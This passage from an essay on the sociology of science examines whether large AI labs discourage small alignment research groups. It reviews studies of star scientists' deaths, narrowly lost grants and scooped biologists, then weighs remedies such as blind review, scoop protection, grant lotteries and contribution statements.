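Data on whole cohorts are better because they include people who are not well known. MATS tracked its fellows' publications and grouped the fellows by the last cohort they attended. In the six older cohorts, 146 of 199 fellows, or 73 percent, had at least one publication, and the median ranged from one to three across those cohorts. In the three most recent cohorts, only 69 of 183 had published, but some fellows in those cohorts had finished just six months earlier. So the typical fellow publishes something, given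 time.

The typical fellow's paper, however, doesn't attract much attention. MATS's 150 or so papers had about 7,400 citations, an average of roughly 49. Their combined h-index was 37, so no more than 37 of them had over 37 citations. At least three quarters of the papers were therefore below the average, which a minority of highly cited papers raised. This pattern is usual in science and doesn't show that readers undervalued the less-cited papers.

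MATS makes offers to about one applicant in 18, then provides a mentor, a stipend and a computing budget. The fellows' record shows what selected newcomers can do with that support, but an independent researcher without it may do much worse. The 804 conference papers with no known link to a safety organisation are closer to ordinary research, but those conferences accept only 20 to 30 percent of submissions. People who stopped submitting don't appear in any of these figures.

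But whether small groups are discouraged depends on how much credit they expect, and they see the same famous cases as everyone else. A group that has watched OpenAI build on a nonprofit's discovery may expect more credit than it is likely to get. Even a few untypical successes could therefore keep many small groups publishing.

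## How researchers respond when eminent rivals dominate

Nobody seems to have directly measured discouragement among alignment researchers. The best evidence comes from other sciences, where researchers have studied what happened after events that depended partly on luck: a famous scientist died early, an application narrowly missed a grant, or a rival published the same result a little sooner.

### When a famous scientist dies

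If famous scientists keep other people out of their subjects, more people should enter after those scientists die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research.

To define the subfields these stars worked in, they took the papers each star's laboratory published in the last five years of the star's life. For each paper, they used a tool from the medical database PubMed to find articles with similar words and subject keywords. They counted each cluster of articles, typically fewer than a hundred, as a subfield. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. They left out the star's own papers so that the death couldn't lower the count just by removing an author.

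Relative to the comparison subfields, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent after the death, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. If the star's presence was the cause, these outsiders had been publishing about 8 percent less in the subfield than they otherwise would have. The effect grew with time, and after five years the outsiders' extra papers made up for the ones the co-authors were no longer writing.

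Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before, though few were new to science. They took on the subfield's central questions, but the growth came from papers that cited only work from outside it. Judging by citations, many of these papers were very good. The number that reached the most-cited 1 percent of biomedical papers rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise.

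Few stars had the power to keep people out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. The growth in outsiders' papers was also concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent stars, at about 13 percent where the star had an above-average number of citations and about 4 percent, which could be chance, where the star had fewer. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to put outsiders off. The comparison by eminence is weaker evidence than the main result, because the subfields of very eminent stars may differ in other ways.

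An eminent scientist's death removes both a famous name and a productive competitor who might have published first. We therefore can't tell from the study whether outsiders had stayed away because they expected too little credit or because they expected to be beaten to publication.

The outsiders didn't publish more in total after the star died. Their extra papers replaced papers they would have written on other subjects. So the stars seem to have changed what outsiders worked on without reducing how much they published. If large labs have the same effect, small groups will avoid the labs' favourite topics but won't give up research.

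### Losing a grant by a small margin

People may also stop competing after they lose. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied recent PhDs in the Netherlands who applied for an early-career grant of €250,000. The funder ranked the applicants and funded everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above the cut-off had almost the same scores as those just below it, so luck largely decided which of them won.

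Twenty-six percent of the narrow winners later won a larger mid-career grant from the same programme, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in grants than the losers, not counting the first grant. By 2018, 28 percent of the winners had become full professors, compared with 19 percent of the losers.

Part of the gap arose because only 40 percent of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 percent of the winners. Among those who applied, about 25 percent of the losers and 44 percent of the winners succeeded, so 10 percent of all losers and 26 percent of all winners got the grant. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same 25 percent success rate, about 15 percent of them would have got it, which would close 30 percent of the gap. If we use the winners' success rate instead, the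 difference in applications accounts for about half of the gap. Both estimates assume that the people who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did. They are probably too high if people with weaker proposals were more likely to stay away.

Bol and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the losers had left academia or moved abroad. They suggest discouragement and a lack of resources as reasons, but they didn't ask the applicants, so they can't say how much each one mattered. Someone without a grant may have no time to prepare a strong proposal, and then not applying is sensible.

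However, Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cut-off in later publications or citations, so losing didn't noticeably reduce research. This matters for the argument about small groups because it shows that people can give up on one kind of competition and still publish as much as before. The result comes from one Dutch programme, and the effect on applications could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

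### Whether setbacks make people better or make them leave

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, made a similar comparison in the United States. Among scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years, they compared 561 whose latest application narrowly won funding with 623 whose latest application narrowly missed it. The winners received about $1.3 million each over five years.

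A near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. Disappearing meant never again applying for or receiving an NIH grant. Some of these scientists may have continued with other funding, but a single loss seems to have ended a fair number of careers in NIH-funded research.

Those in the near-miss group who stayed published about as many papers as the winners, but a larger share of their papers were hits, meaning they were among the most-cited 5 percent for their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the near-miss group's papers were hits, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners'.

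The setback may have taught people something or made them work harder. But the average could also have risen just because weaker researchers left. Suppose 100 winners all stay, while 13 of 100 equally able near misses leave, and those 13 would never have written a hit. If everyone writes the same number of papers, the near misses' hit rate will rise from 13.3 to 15.3 percent. That is the highest rate that dropping out could produce in this example, and it is still below the actual 16.1 percent.

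Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test on the real data. They removed the winners with the fewest hits and the most papers until both groups had lost the same proportion of people. The near misses were still ahead, so Wang and colleagues concluded that people leaving couldn't explain the whole difference.

This is good evidence, but the test assumes that everyone who stayed after a near miss would also have stayed after a win. If some strong winners found other funding and stopped applying to the NIH, while equally strong near misses had to keep applying, the near misses who stayed would look better than the winners who stayed, even if they had learned nothing from failing.

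The two effects may roughly cancel out for science as a whole. In the example, 87 people with a hit rate of 16.1 percent would write about 5 percent more hits than 100 people with a rate of 13.3 percent. So a setback can hurt the people who leave without reducing the amount of important research.

The two grant studies are evidence about how researchers respond to losing, but neither involves an eminent rival. The winners' applications were about as good as the losers', and many of the winners were beginners too.

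### What scooped biologists lose

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied races between structural biologists who differed in reputation. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to an archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure confidential until the paper comes out, or for a year if none does.

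Hill and Stein could therefore see finished projects that never became papers. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a team had uploaded a structure before a rival's version of the same or a very similar one became public. Winners were slightly more likely to come from top universities, but adjusting for this and other differences barely changed the results.

Scooped teams received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners over five years, which gave them 44 percent of the pair's total. They were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish at all, from a baseline of 88 percent. These results are far from the winner-takes-all race that researchers often describe.

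The journal a scooped paper appeared in accounted for most of its citation penalty. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped paper received about 16 percent fewer citations, but only about 4 percent fewer after adjusting for the journal. Scooped papers published within a month of the winner's had no citation penalty, while those published about eight months later received half as many citations.

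The penalty also depended on who the rival was. Hill and Stein used each team's record and university to predict its citations, then split the teams into better-known and lesser-known halves.

| Race | Winner's share of citations | Scooped team's share |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams from the same half | 55% | 45% |
| Better-known team beats lesser-known team | 65% | 35% |
| Lesser-known team beats better-known team | 46% | 54% |

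A team that came second to an equally well-known rival got about 45% of the citations. A lesser-known team that came second to a better-known one got about ten percentage points less. Lesser-known teams got less than half of the citations even when they came first.

This is close to the test Merton proposed in 1968, and the result supports him. The structures were about equally good on two technical measures, so the better-known teams didn't seem to be doing better experiments. They may have written better papers or explained more clearly why their structures mattered, which the measures wouldn't detect.

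Being scooped hurt newcomers more. Among scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less, those who lost a race received 34 percent fewer citations to their other work over the next five years. For more experienced scientists, the difference was 16 percent. Newcomers who lost were also about 12 percent less likely to publish another biomedical paper in that period. This is the study's clearest sign that losing a race drives some scientists out of the field.

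Hill and Stein also looked at 1,778 teams that had collected their data but not finished when a rival's structure came out. Those that continued usually made the project bigger. They took about 1.4 years longer than teams scooped at the last stage, included more structures, and wrote more about what the molecule does. But the archive would not include teams that gave up before uploading anything, so the study misses the projects that a rival was most likely to stop.

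Biologists expect being scooped to do much more harm than this. In a survey of 822 of them, the average respondent expected a scooped paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winning paper, or 29 percent of the pair's total. Respondents put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 percent, while the chance estimated from the archive was about 3 percent, or 8 percent for the most comparable projects. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), published by Northwestern University's business school, that scientists think the consequences are "catastrophic when they're probably not". Only 9 percent of the people contacted for the survey replied, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer.

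Fear of losing seems to make biologists hurry. According to Kellogg Insight, teams in the most competitive races uploaded their protein structures two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority proteins, but their work was significantly worse. Only 6 percent of survey respondents said they would abandon a manuscript after a rival scooped it.

### Putting the measured share into the model

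In the model of the decision to publish, *s* is the share of its credit that a small group keeps if a lab publishes the same finding. The 44 percent that Hill and Stein measured is slightly different, because it is the scooped paper's share of the two papers' combined citations. If the two papers divide a fixed amount of credit, *s* is 0.44. If the second paper takes nothing away from the first, the scooped team keeps 79 percent of what it would have had, and *s* is 0.79. The true value is probably in between.

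The table uses the same invented numbers as before: a researcher with no rival earns 100 units of credit, writing up finished work takes effort worth 40 units, and the whole project takes effort worth 70.

| Source of *s* | *s* | Expected credit if the chance of overlap is 80% | Writes up finished work if the chance of overlap is | Starts the project if the chance of overlap is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
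| Earlier pessimistic assumption | 0.10 | 28 | below 67% | below 33% |
| What biologists expect | 0.29 | 43 | below 85% | below 42% |
| Lesser-known team scooped by better-known one | 0.35 | 48 | below 92% | below 46% |
| Average scooped team, fixed credit | 0.44 | 55 | anything | below 54% |
| Average scooped team, credit not fixed | 0.79 | 83 | anything | anything |

Whichever measured share applies, the group should write up finished work unless a lab is almost certain to publish the same thing. This fits what the biologists did, since scooped teams published nearly as often as winners. But the biologists had unusually little work left, because they had finished the research and many had already submitted a paper.

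A little-known group facing a famous lab shouldn't start a new project if the chance of overlap is above 46 percent. If the group overestimates the penalty for being scooped, that limit falls only slightly, to 42 percent. A group that shared the biologists' beliefs about both the penalty and the chance of being scooped would expect 81 units of credit and would still go ahead.

The results are less encouraging for a group that readers undervalue even when it has no rival. Suppose it gets 50 units of credit as the sole discoverer and 35 if a lab publishes first. It should write up finished work as long as the chance of overlap is below two thirds. But it can never recover the 70 units it costs to do a project from the beginning, even if no lab works on the subject. For a group like this, the bigger problem is how little credit it gets in the first place. (It would be wrong to give this group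 35 percent of 50, because the 35 percent already includes the effect of its reputation.)

### How well these results carry over to alignment

Of the four studies, the one about star scientists who died is the closest to the question about large labs, because it examines whether outsiders avoid a subject while someone eminent dominates it. The scientists it covers depend on grants and journals, but hardly any of the stars controlled either, so the study applies to alignment better than we might expect. Alignment researchers can post a preprint or a forum article without anyone's permission, but they can still be reluctant to compete with a famous name.

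The comparison fails when research depends on equipment that outsiders can't use. Azoulay and colleagues warn that insiders are more likely to take over after a star dies if the research needs expensive, specialised equipment, and they leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research. A large lab owns the models that many alignment researchers want to study. If it left a subject but kept its unreleased models private, outsiders still couldn't do the experiments that need them.

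Where discouraged researchers go also matters. Life scientists who avoided a star's subfield published elsewhere in the life sciences. An alignment researcher who avoids interpretability because of Anthropic may leave for ordinary machine learning, which would be a loss to alignment.

We can learn from the grant studies how small groups might respond to rejection, but little about the labs. Alignment has built what Transformer calls a "parallel universe", with its own training and funding, and large labs mostly don't compete with small groups for that money. Rejection might be more damaging in alignment than in the Netherlands, because an independent researcher whose salary depends on one grant can't carry on as easily as someone with a university job. With only a few donors to ask, there may also be nowhere else to apply. Any resulting discouragement would come from how funders distribute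 money, so making the labs less prominent wouldn't prevent it.

It is hard to say whether scooped alignment researchers would lose more or less than biologists. Most of the biologists' penalty came through journals, which matter much less in alignment. Preprints also help, because a group that hears about a rival's paper can post its own within days, and papers that came out within a month of the rival's had no penalty. In the survey, 80 percent of biologists said they rarely or never circulated a preprint. Two teams studying deception in a model are less likely to produce the same result than two teams working out the shape of the same protein, so a second paper usually adds something.

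On the other hand, a lab with an unreleased model may be many months ahead, and the penalty grows with the delay. Without journals, readers may rely more on names to choose what to read. The gap in reputation is also much wider. The lesser-known biology teams were only in the bottom half of their field, and many were at respectable universities, whereas an unknown independent researcher may be competing with OpenAI. For a gap that wide, 35 percent could easily be too high.

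These studies make it plausible that large labs affect which topics small groups choose and that newcomers suffer most from losing. They give much less support to the idea that researchers stop publishing work they have already done.

### Studies that could settle the question

Researchers could track what small groups publish on a topic before and after a large lab takes it up, and compare it with topics that had been growing at the same rate but that no large lab entered. Suppose small groups publish 20 papers in the year before a lab enters and 30 in the year after, while on similar topics the number rises from 20 to 40. Their output grew, but it is 25 percent lower than we'd expect without the lab.

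Arb Research's review of technical AI safety work from 2025, which has a public spreadsheet of research agendas and papers, could serve as a starting point. It includes blog posts as well as papers, so a group that switched to blogging wouldn't look as if it had stopped publishing. But its compilers say they mostly miss early-stage work. The researchers should also follow individual authors to see whether those who leave the topic move to another part of alignment, join the lab or stop altogether.

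The main difficulty is that labs don't choose topics at random. They probably enter subjects that are about to become popular, which would hide any discouragement of outsiders, and topics that grew at similar rates in the past may not continue to do so. Sudden departures would be more informative. If a lab closed a team for reasons unrelated to its topic, and outsiders then published more on that topic than on comparable ones, the evidence that the lab had discouraged them would be much stronger. Researchers would have to exclude papers by former team members, who might continue the work elsewhere.

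Published papers can't show which work researchers abandoned, so someone also needs to ask them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, notes that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. A survey could ask researchers to list every project from the past two years that produced a result, say which ones they wrote up, and explain why they didn't write up the rest. It should ask for reasons before mentioning large labs, because respondents might otherwise give the answer they think is wanted.

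The survey would have to include people who have left the field, since they are the most likely to have been discouraged. Former fellows and rejected grant applicants would be a better sample than people who have recently published papers. Researchers could also ask respondents how much credit they expect to keep if a lab publishes first, as Hill and Stein did with biologists.

People's memories are unreliable, especially about projects they considered but never started. Funders could help, because applications describe projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. If funders shared old applications in confidence, researchers could check which projects went ahead and which became public. They could then see whether these outcomes differed when a lab entered the topic soon after the application. Applications would serve much the same purpose as the protein archive, but would cover plans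 as well as finished work.

The experiment proposed earlier, with identical summaries under different names, would measure how much attention a small group loses because of who it is. To avoid lying to readers, the researchers could use joint projects between a lab and a small group. Some readers would see only the lab's name and others only the small group's, and everyone would get the full author list afterwards. Each reader could see several summaries, but never the same one twice.

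Suppose 20 percent of readers open a paper under the small group's name and 30 percent under the lab's. The experiment would need only about 290 readers for each name to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Names might matter less to people who know the topic well, so the sample should include both specialists and people from neighbouring areas.

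Even a large difference in attention wouldn't prove that small groups publish less because of it. To test that, the researchers could ask small groups how much credit they expect to lose, then tell a randomly chosen half of them how large the difference really is. If the difference is smaller than the groups feared, and those who were told go on to publish more than the others, fear of losing credit was probably holding them back.

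## Ways to share credit more evenly

Some remedies for concentrated credit are already in use. Conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, journals accept papers even when a rival has published the same result first, funders draw lots between applicants they rate about equally, and authors publish statements of who did what. Most of these practices were developed for journals, conferences and grant panels, so they may do less for alignment research, much of which appears as preprints, forum posts and pages on company websites.

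### Hiding authors' names

Double-blind review should help if the critics are right that a famous name wins favour the work hasn't earned, because it hides authors' names from reviewers. Experiments like the one with Vernon Smith's paper support the practice. But if a paper is also posted as a preprint, reviewers can find the names by searching for its title. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two double-blind computer science conferences, and more than a third said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing.

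Posting a preprint early may have only a small effect on whether a paper is accepted. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) matched 1,486 ICLR submissions that had early preprints with similar submissions that didn't. The estimated effect on acceptance was below four percentage points in seven of their nine analyses, and in four of the nine it could have been chance. The effect was about the same for eminent authors as for others, though the later ICLR studies suggest otherwise.

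The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language processing, tried to limit preprints. Starting in 2018, its *Policies for Review and Citation* barred authors from posting a version with their names on it between one month before the submission deadline and the decision. A group that finished five weeks before the deadline could still post its paper under its own name and then submit it. Critics said the rule hurt early-career researchers, who had to keep quiet while rivals posted similar work. ACL dropped the rule in early 2024.

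*The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) tracked 46,923 papers at ACL venues. The share with a preprint available during review rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 39 percent in 2024 and 48 percent in 2025. In 2019, the 50 institutions that published the most posted preprints early about as often as those ranked below 250th. By 2025, the rate was 52 percent for the top 50 and 36 percent for those below 250th.

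Pranav and colleagues also analysed 1,923 reviews. Papers from the top 50 institutions averaged 3.47 out of 5 when the reviewer reported knowing the author and 3.21 otherwise. Recognition made no significant difference to scores for papers from other institutions. They call the higher scores inflation, and argue that quality can't explain them because every paper in the sample was good enough to be accepted. That is a weak control, because accepted papers still vary in quality and reviewers are more likely to have heard of the best ones.

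Their conclusion that the limit failed to protect underrepresented researchers is also stronger than the evidence supports. It relies heavily on the opinions of 75 survey respondents and 14 interviewees, and the reviews date from late 2023 onwards, so they can't show how scores changed when the limit ended. If recognising authors does inflate scores for papers from top institutions, that is a reason to hide names more effectively.

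ACL now uses milder measures. ACL Rolling Review, its shared reviewing system, lets authors post papers publicly whenever they like but gives priority to reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper. It warns that reviewers will be harder to find for widely publicised work, and conferences give awards for unpublicised work. A small group can therefore post early to establish the date of its finding.

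STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has dropped double-blind review. Its *Call for Papers* for 2026 required it, but submissions for 2027 carry the authors' names and are open to the public. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says that AI tools now let people produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and that it wants authors who will stand behind their work. Names also make it easier to find reviewers without a conflict of interest. These reasons have little to do with credit. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.

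The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as the year before. Decisions aren't due until February 2027, so it's too early to know whether famous authors will do better. Readers can check a proof without knowing its author, but a committee with this many papers must also choose which results are important and which proofs to read closely. A familiar name could easily influence both choices. The videos may help unknown authors by letting them show directly that they understand the work.

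STOC could have held authors responsible without showing their names to reviewers. ICLR, which is also struggling with the number of AI-written papers, hides names during review and reveals them afterwards, even for rejected papers (*Submission policies for ICLR 2027*).

### What reviewers lose when names disappear

The main objection to hiding names is that an author's record is useful information, though how useful depends on what else reviewers have. In the earlier example, papers by eminent authors averaged 6 in quality and papers by unknown authors averaged 4. Suppose that half of all papers have eminent authors, and that a reviewer's errors and the quality of papers within each group both have a variance of 1. A sensible reviewer who sees the name will typically be wrong by about 0.71 points, and one who doesn't, by about 0.82. If two reviewers judge the paper independently without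 seeing the name, their combined estimate will typically be wrong by about 0.63.

So in this example, a second opinion is worth more than the author's name. It also costs more, and reviewers are scarce.

Another response is to reveal the names at the end of the review. A working group at STScI, the institute that runs the Hubble telescope's science programme, recommended that panels judge most of each proposal anonymously and then do a "sensibility check" with the names visible. This suits proposals, because a panel has to know whether the team can carry out its plan. There is less reason to check names when the work is already finished.

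Ibrahim and colleagues point out that double-blind review exists to stop reviewers from judging a paper by its authors' prestige, whether or not prestige is an accurate guide. Someone who accepts that purpose has already decided to give up some accuracy to be fair to individual authors.

Hiding names would cover the many alignment papers that now go through conferences, but not forum posts or lab web pages, where readers see the name first. Alignment researchers may also be keener than most to publicise work early. In Pranav's survey, 22 percent of respondents in a group of fields that included safety and alignment promoted papers before submitting them, compared with 7 percent in a group that included machine translation, though these percentages represent only a handful of people. Funders and fellowship programmes could hide names more easily, since most applications aren't public.

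### Accepting scooped papers

In 2018 the journal *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider papers that confirm or extend a study another group had just published. *The importance of being second* (2018), its editorial on the policy, argues that a finding is more trustworthy when two groups reach it independently. The second group has six months from the first publication to submit. According to PLOS Biology's *Journal Information*, the second study must be at least as rigorous as the first, and the journal won't consider preliminary "placeholder" studies. PLOS (2021) reports that the publisher extended the policy to all its journals in 2020.

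Other journals offer narrower protection. *Nature Communications* promised in *Strength in numbers* (2020) to disregard competing papers that come out while a submission is under review or revision. *eLife* already had a similar rule, and *Publishing in the time of COVID-19* extended it to rival preprints that appear before submission, so that authors wouldn't feel pressure to post too early.

Both sides of the argument about credit can support this remedy. Critics can say the second team did the same work and deserves similar recognition. Someone who agrees with Strevens that credit should follow contribution can count an independent confirmation as a contribution.

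The best reason to expect this policy to work is that scooped papers in structural biology lost citations mostly because they appeared in less prestigious journals. If the journal's prestige brought the citations, publishing the second paper in an equally prestigious journal should remove much of the penalty. *Creating a smoother path to scientific publication*, an article about journals with such policies, says that the second paper can often get as many citations as the first, especially if it follows within weeks or months. The structural biology results support this for a delay of a few weeks, but not for a delay of many months.

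The policy has helped at least one scooped team. Jin-Soo Kim's group published a result before Jacob Corn's, and *PLOS Biology* later accepted Corn's paper. Kim welcomed the decision in *Sometimes you’re the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* and wrote that scooped researchers most likely don't get a second chance. The protein data suggest that this is too pessimistic, since most scooped teams still published.

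Scoop protection takes up reviewers' time and journal space that could go to new findings. It could also reward someone who reads a published result, repeats it quickly and claims to have been working on it all along. The requirement for equal rigour makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

Protecting teams that come second may not favour small groups, either. When better-known biology teams came second to lesser-known ones, they still got more than half of the citations, and publishing in an equally good journal might increase their share. A small alignment group that beat a large lab could lose credit in the same way.

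Alignment researchers have less need for this remedy, because no editor can stop a scooped group from posting its paper online. They need readers to notice the second paper and cite both. An ACL rule would help. Under it, any work that appeared less than three months before the deadline counts as contemporaneous, so authors should cite it but don't have to run extra experiments for comparison. This is valuable for a small group that lacks the resources to match a lab's experiments.

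But fixed windows work poorly for research on unreleased models. If a lab publishes a finding seven months before outsiders can use the model, a six-month window will close before anyone else can start. For such work, the window should open when the model becomes available.

### Drawing lots for grants

In a partial lottery, a panel funds the applications it clearly wants, rejects the clearly weak ones, and draws lots among the rest. Funders in New Zealand and Switzerland have used versions of this.

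The argument for a lottery is that panels can't reliably rank applicants of nearly equal merit, so their choices are already partly random. The conference peer-review experiment, in which two committees often chose different papers, gives some support for this. Borderline decisions are also the ones in which prestige seems to matter, and prestige couldn't affect a random draw.

A lottery has to be limited to a narrow range of applications. Among the ICLR papers that Ibrahim and colleagues classed as borderline, about 12 percent of those at the bottom of the range were accepted, compared with 86 percent at the top. The area chairs may have trusted the scores too much, but a lottery across the whole range would give all these papers the same chance and discard much of the reviewers' information.

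Suppose 100 applicants are close to the funding line, half of them from well-known institutions, and there is money for 40. A panel that favours familiar names might fund 24 from the well-known institutions and 16 from the others. A random draw would fund 20 from each group on average.

But 60 people would still go without, and the Dutch grant study found that narrow losers were much less likely than narrow winners to get a later grant. A lottery makes the first opportunity fairer but doesn't prevent the winners from pulling ahead afterwards. The draw might reduce the later gap if everyone knew about it. The next panel would have no reason to see the earlier grant as a sign of merit, and losers might be more willing to apply again because nobody had judged their work to be worse.

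Funders can test this by following both the winners and the losers of a draw, since random selection makes the two groups comparable. The test would take years, because the gaps in the Dutch study built up over eight years. The existing schemes run smoothly, but that shows only that a draw is practical.

Lotteries have drawbacks even when the panel can't rank the middle group. They may attract more mediocre applications, because anyone who gets into the draw has a real chance. The panel can also favour famous applicants when it decides who enters, unless the applications are also anonymous.

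A lottery could help alignment researchers wherever they publish, because it awards places or funding before there is anything to publish. MATS, which turns away most of its applicants, could draw lots among those near its cut-off. Comparing those who won the draw with those who lost would also show how much the programme helps people, rather than how well it selects them. A donor with ten very different proposals has less reason to use a lottery, and a lottery would not change whose papers people read.

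### Saying who did what

A contribution statement lists what each author did. It gives readers more information, unlike the remedies so far, which withhold information or leave decisions to chance. Many journals use a standard set of 14 roles called CRediT, which includes having the idea, writing the software and raising the money. Even people who think eminent scientists deserve their credit can support these statements, because they can record that the famous author had the crucial idea.

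The weakness of a contribution statement is that authors write it themselves, and the senior author may have the final say. Most people who see a citation will never read the statement, so it helps most when someone, such as a hiring committee, has a reason to check it.

Author order is a more visible way to share credit. Zuckerman found that, among laureates who listed junior colleagues first, those who were already eminent before winning the prize started doing so earlier in their careers. Merton, judging from what laureates said rather than from measurement, thought the habit probably expressed their good intentions better than it corrected the imbalance. One laureate expected to get the credit even if his name came last, but said that if it came first, everyone would think the others were "just technicians". This suggests that listing juniors first does help them, though not enough to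 correct the imbalance.

Handfield and Zollman used their model to study how such customs arise. Before starting work, a junior and a senior researcher each propose a rule, either that the larger contributor is listed first or that the junior always is. The collaboration fails only if the junior insists on always being first and the senior insists on ordering by contribution. A senior who is likely to contribute more also has more to lose if the collaboration fails. Such seniors therefore learn to give way faster, out of self-interest, and the junior-first custom is more likely to take hold.

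In a second model, ordering names by contribution led to more successful collaborations than customs that ignore contribution, because people who expected to do most of the work were put off if the order wouldn't show it. This counts against the laureates' habit of always putting the junior author first, since readers learn nothing from that order and may fall back on the name they know. But the model has only two hypothetical authors, and some readers in it give the senior author all the credit whatever the order, so no rule about order can solve the whole problem.

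Conference rules can also make attribution worse. ICLR now lets an author submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. Such papers made up about 20 percent of submissions in 2026, and those that were reviewed were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The limit should reduce the number of weak papers, but it gives a newcomer with two good papers a reason to add an established researcher as a co-author on the second. ICLR acknowledges that this could encourage "gift authorships" for people who contributed nothing. Readers might then credit the newcomer's work to the better-known co-author.

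Of the four remedies, clearer attribution is the easiest to apply to alignment research, because a preprint, forum post or company web page can include a statement of who did what without anyone's permission. When a fellow at MATS or Anthropic leads a project, whoever writes the announcement could name the fellow as lead in the first lines, before naming the lab. People may still call it "the Anthropic paper", but a journalist or employer who opens the page will see who did the work.

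Statements should also cover what AI did. STOC suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if the authors used no AI. In the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system, a dated list of which decisions people made and which they left to the agents would have given outside scientists something to check.
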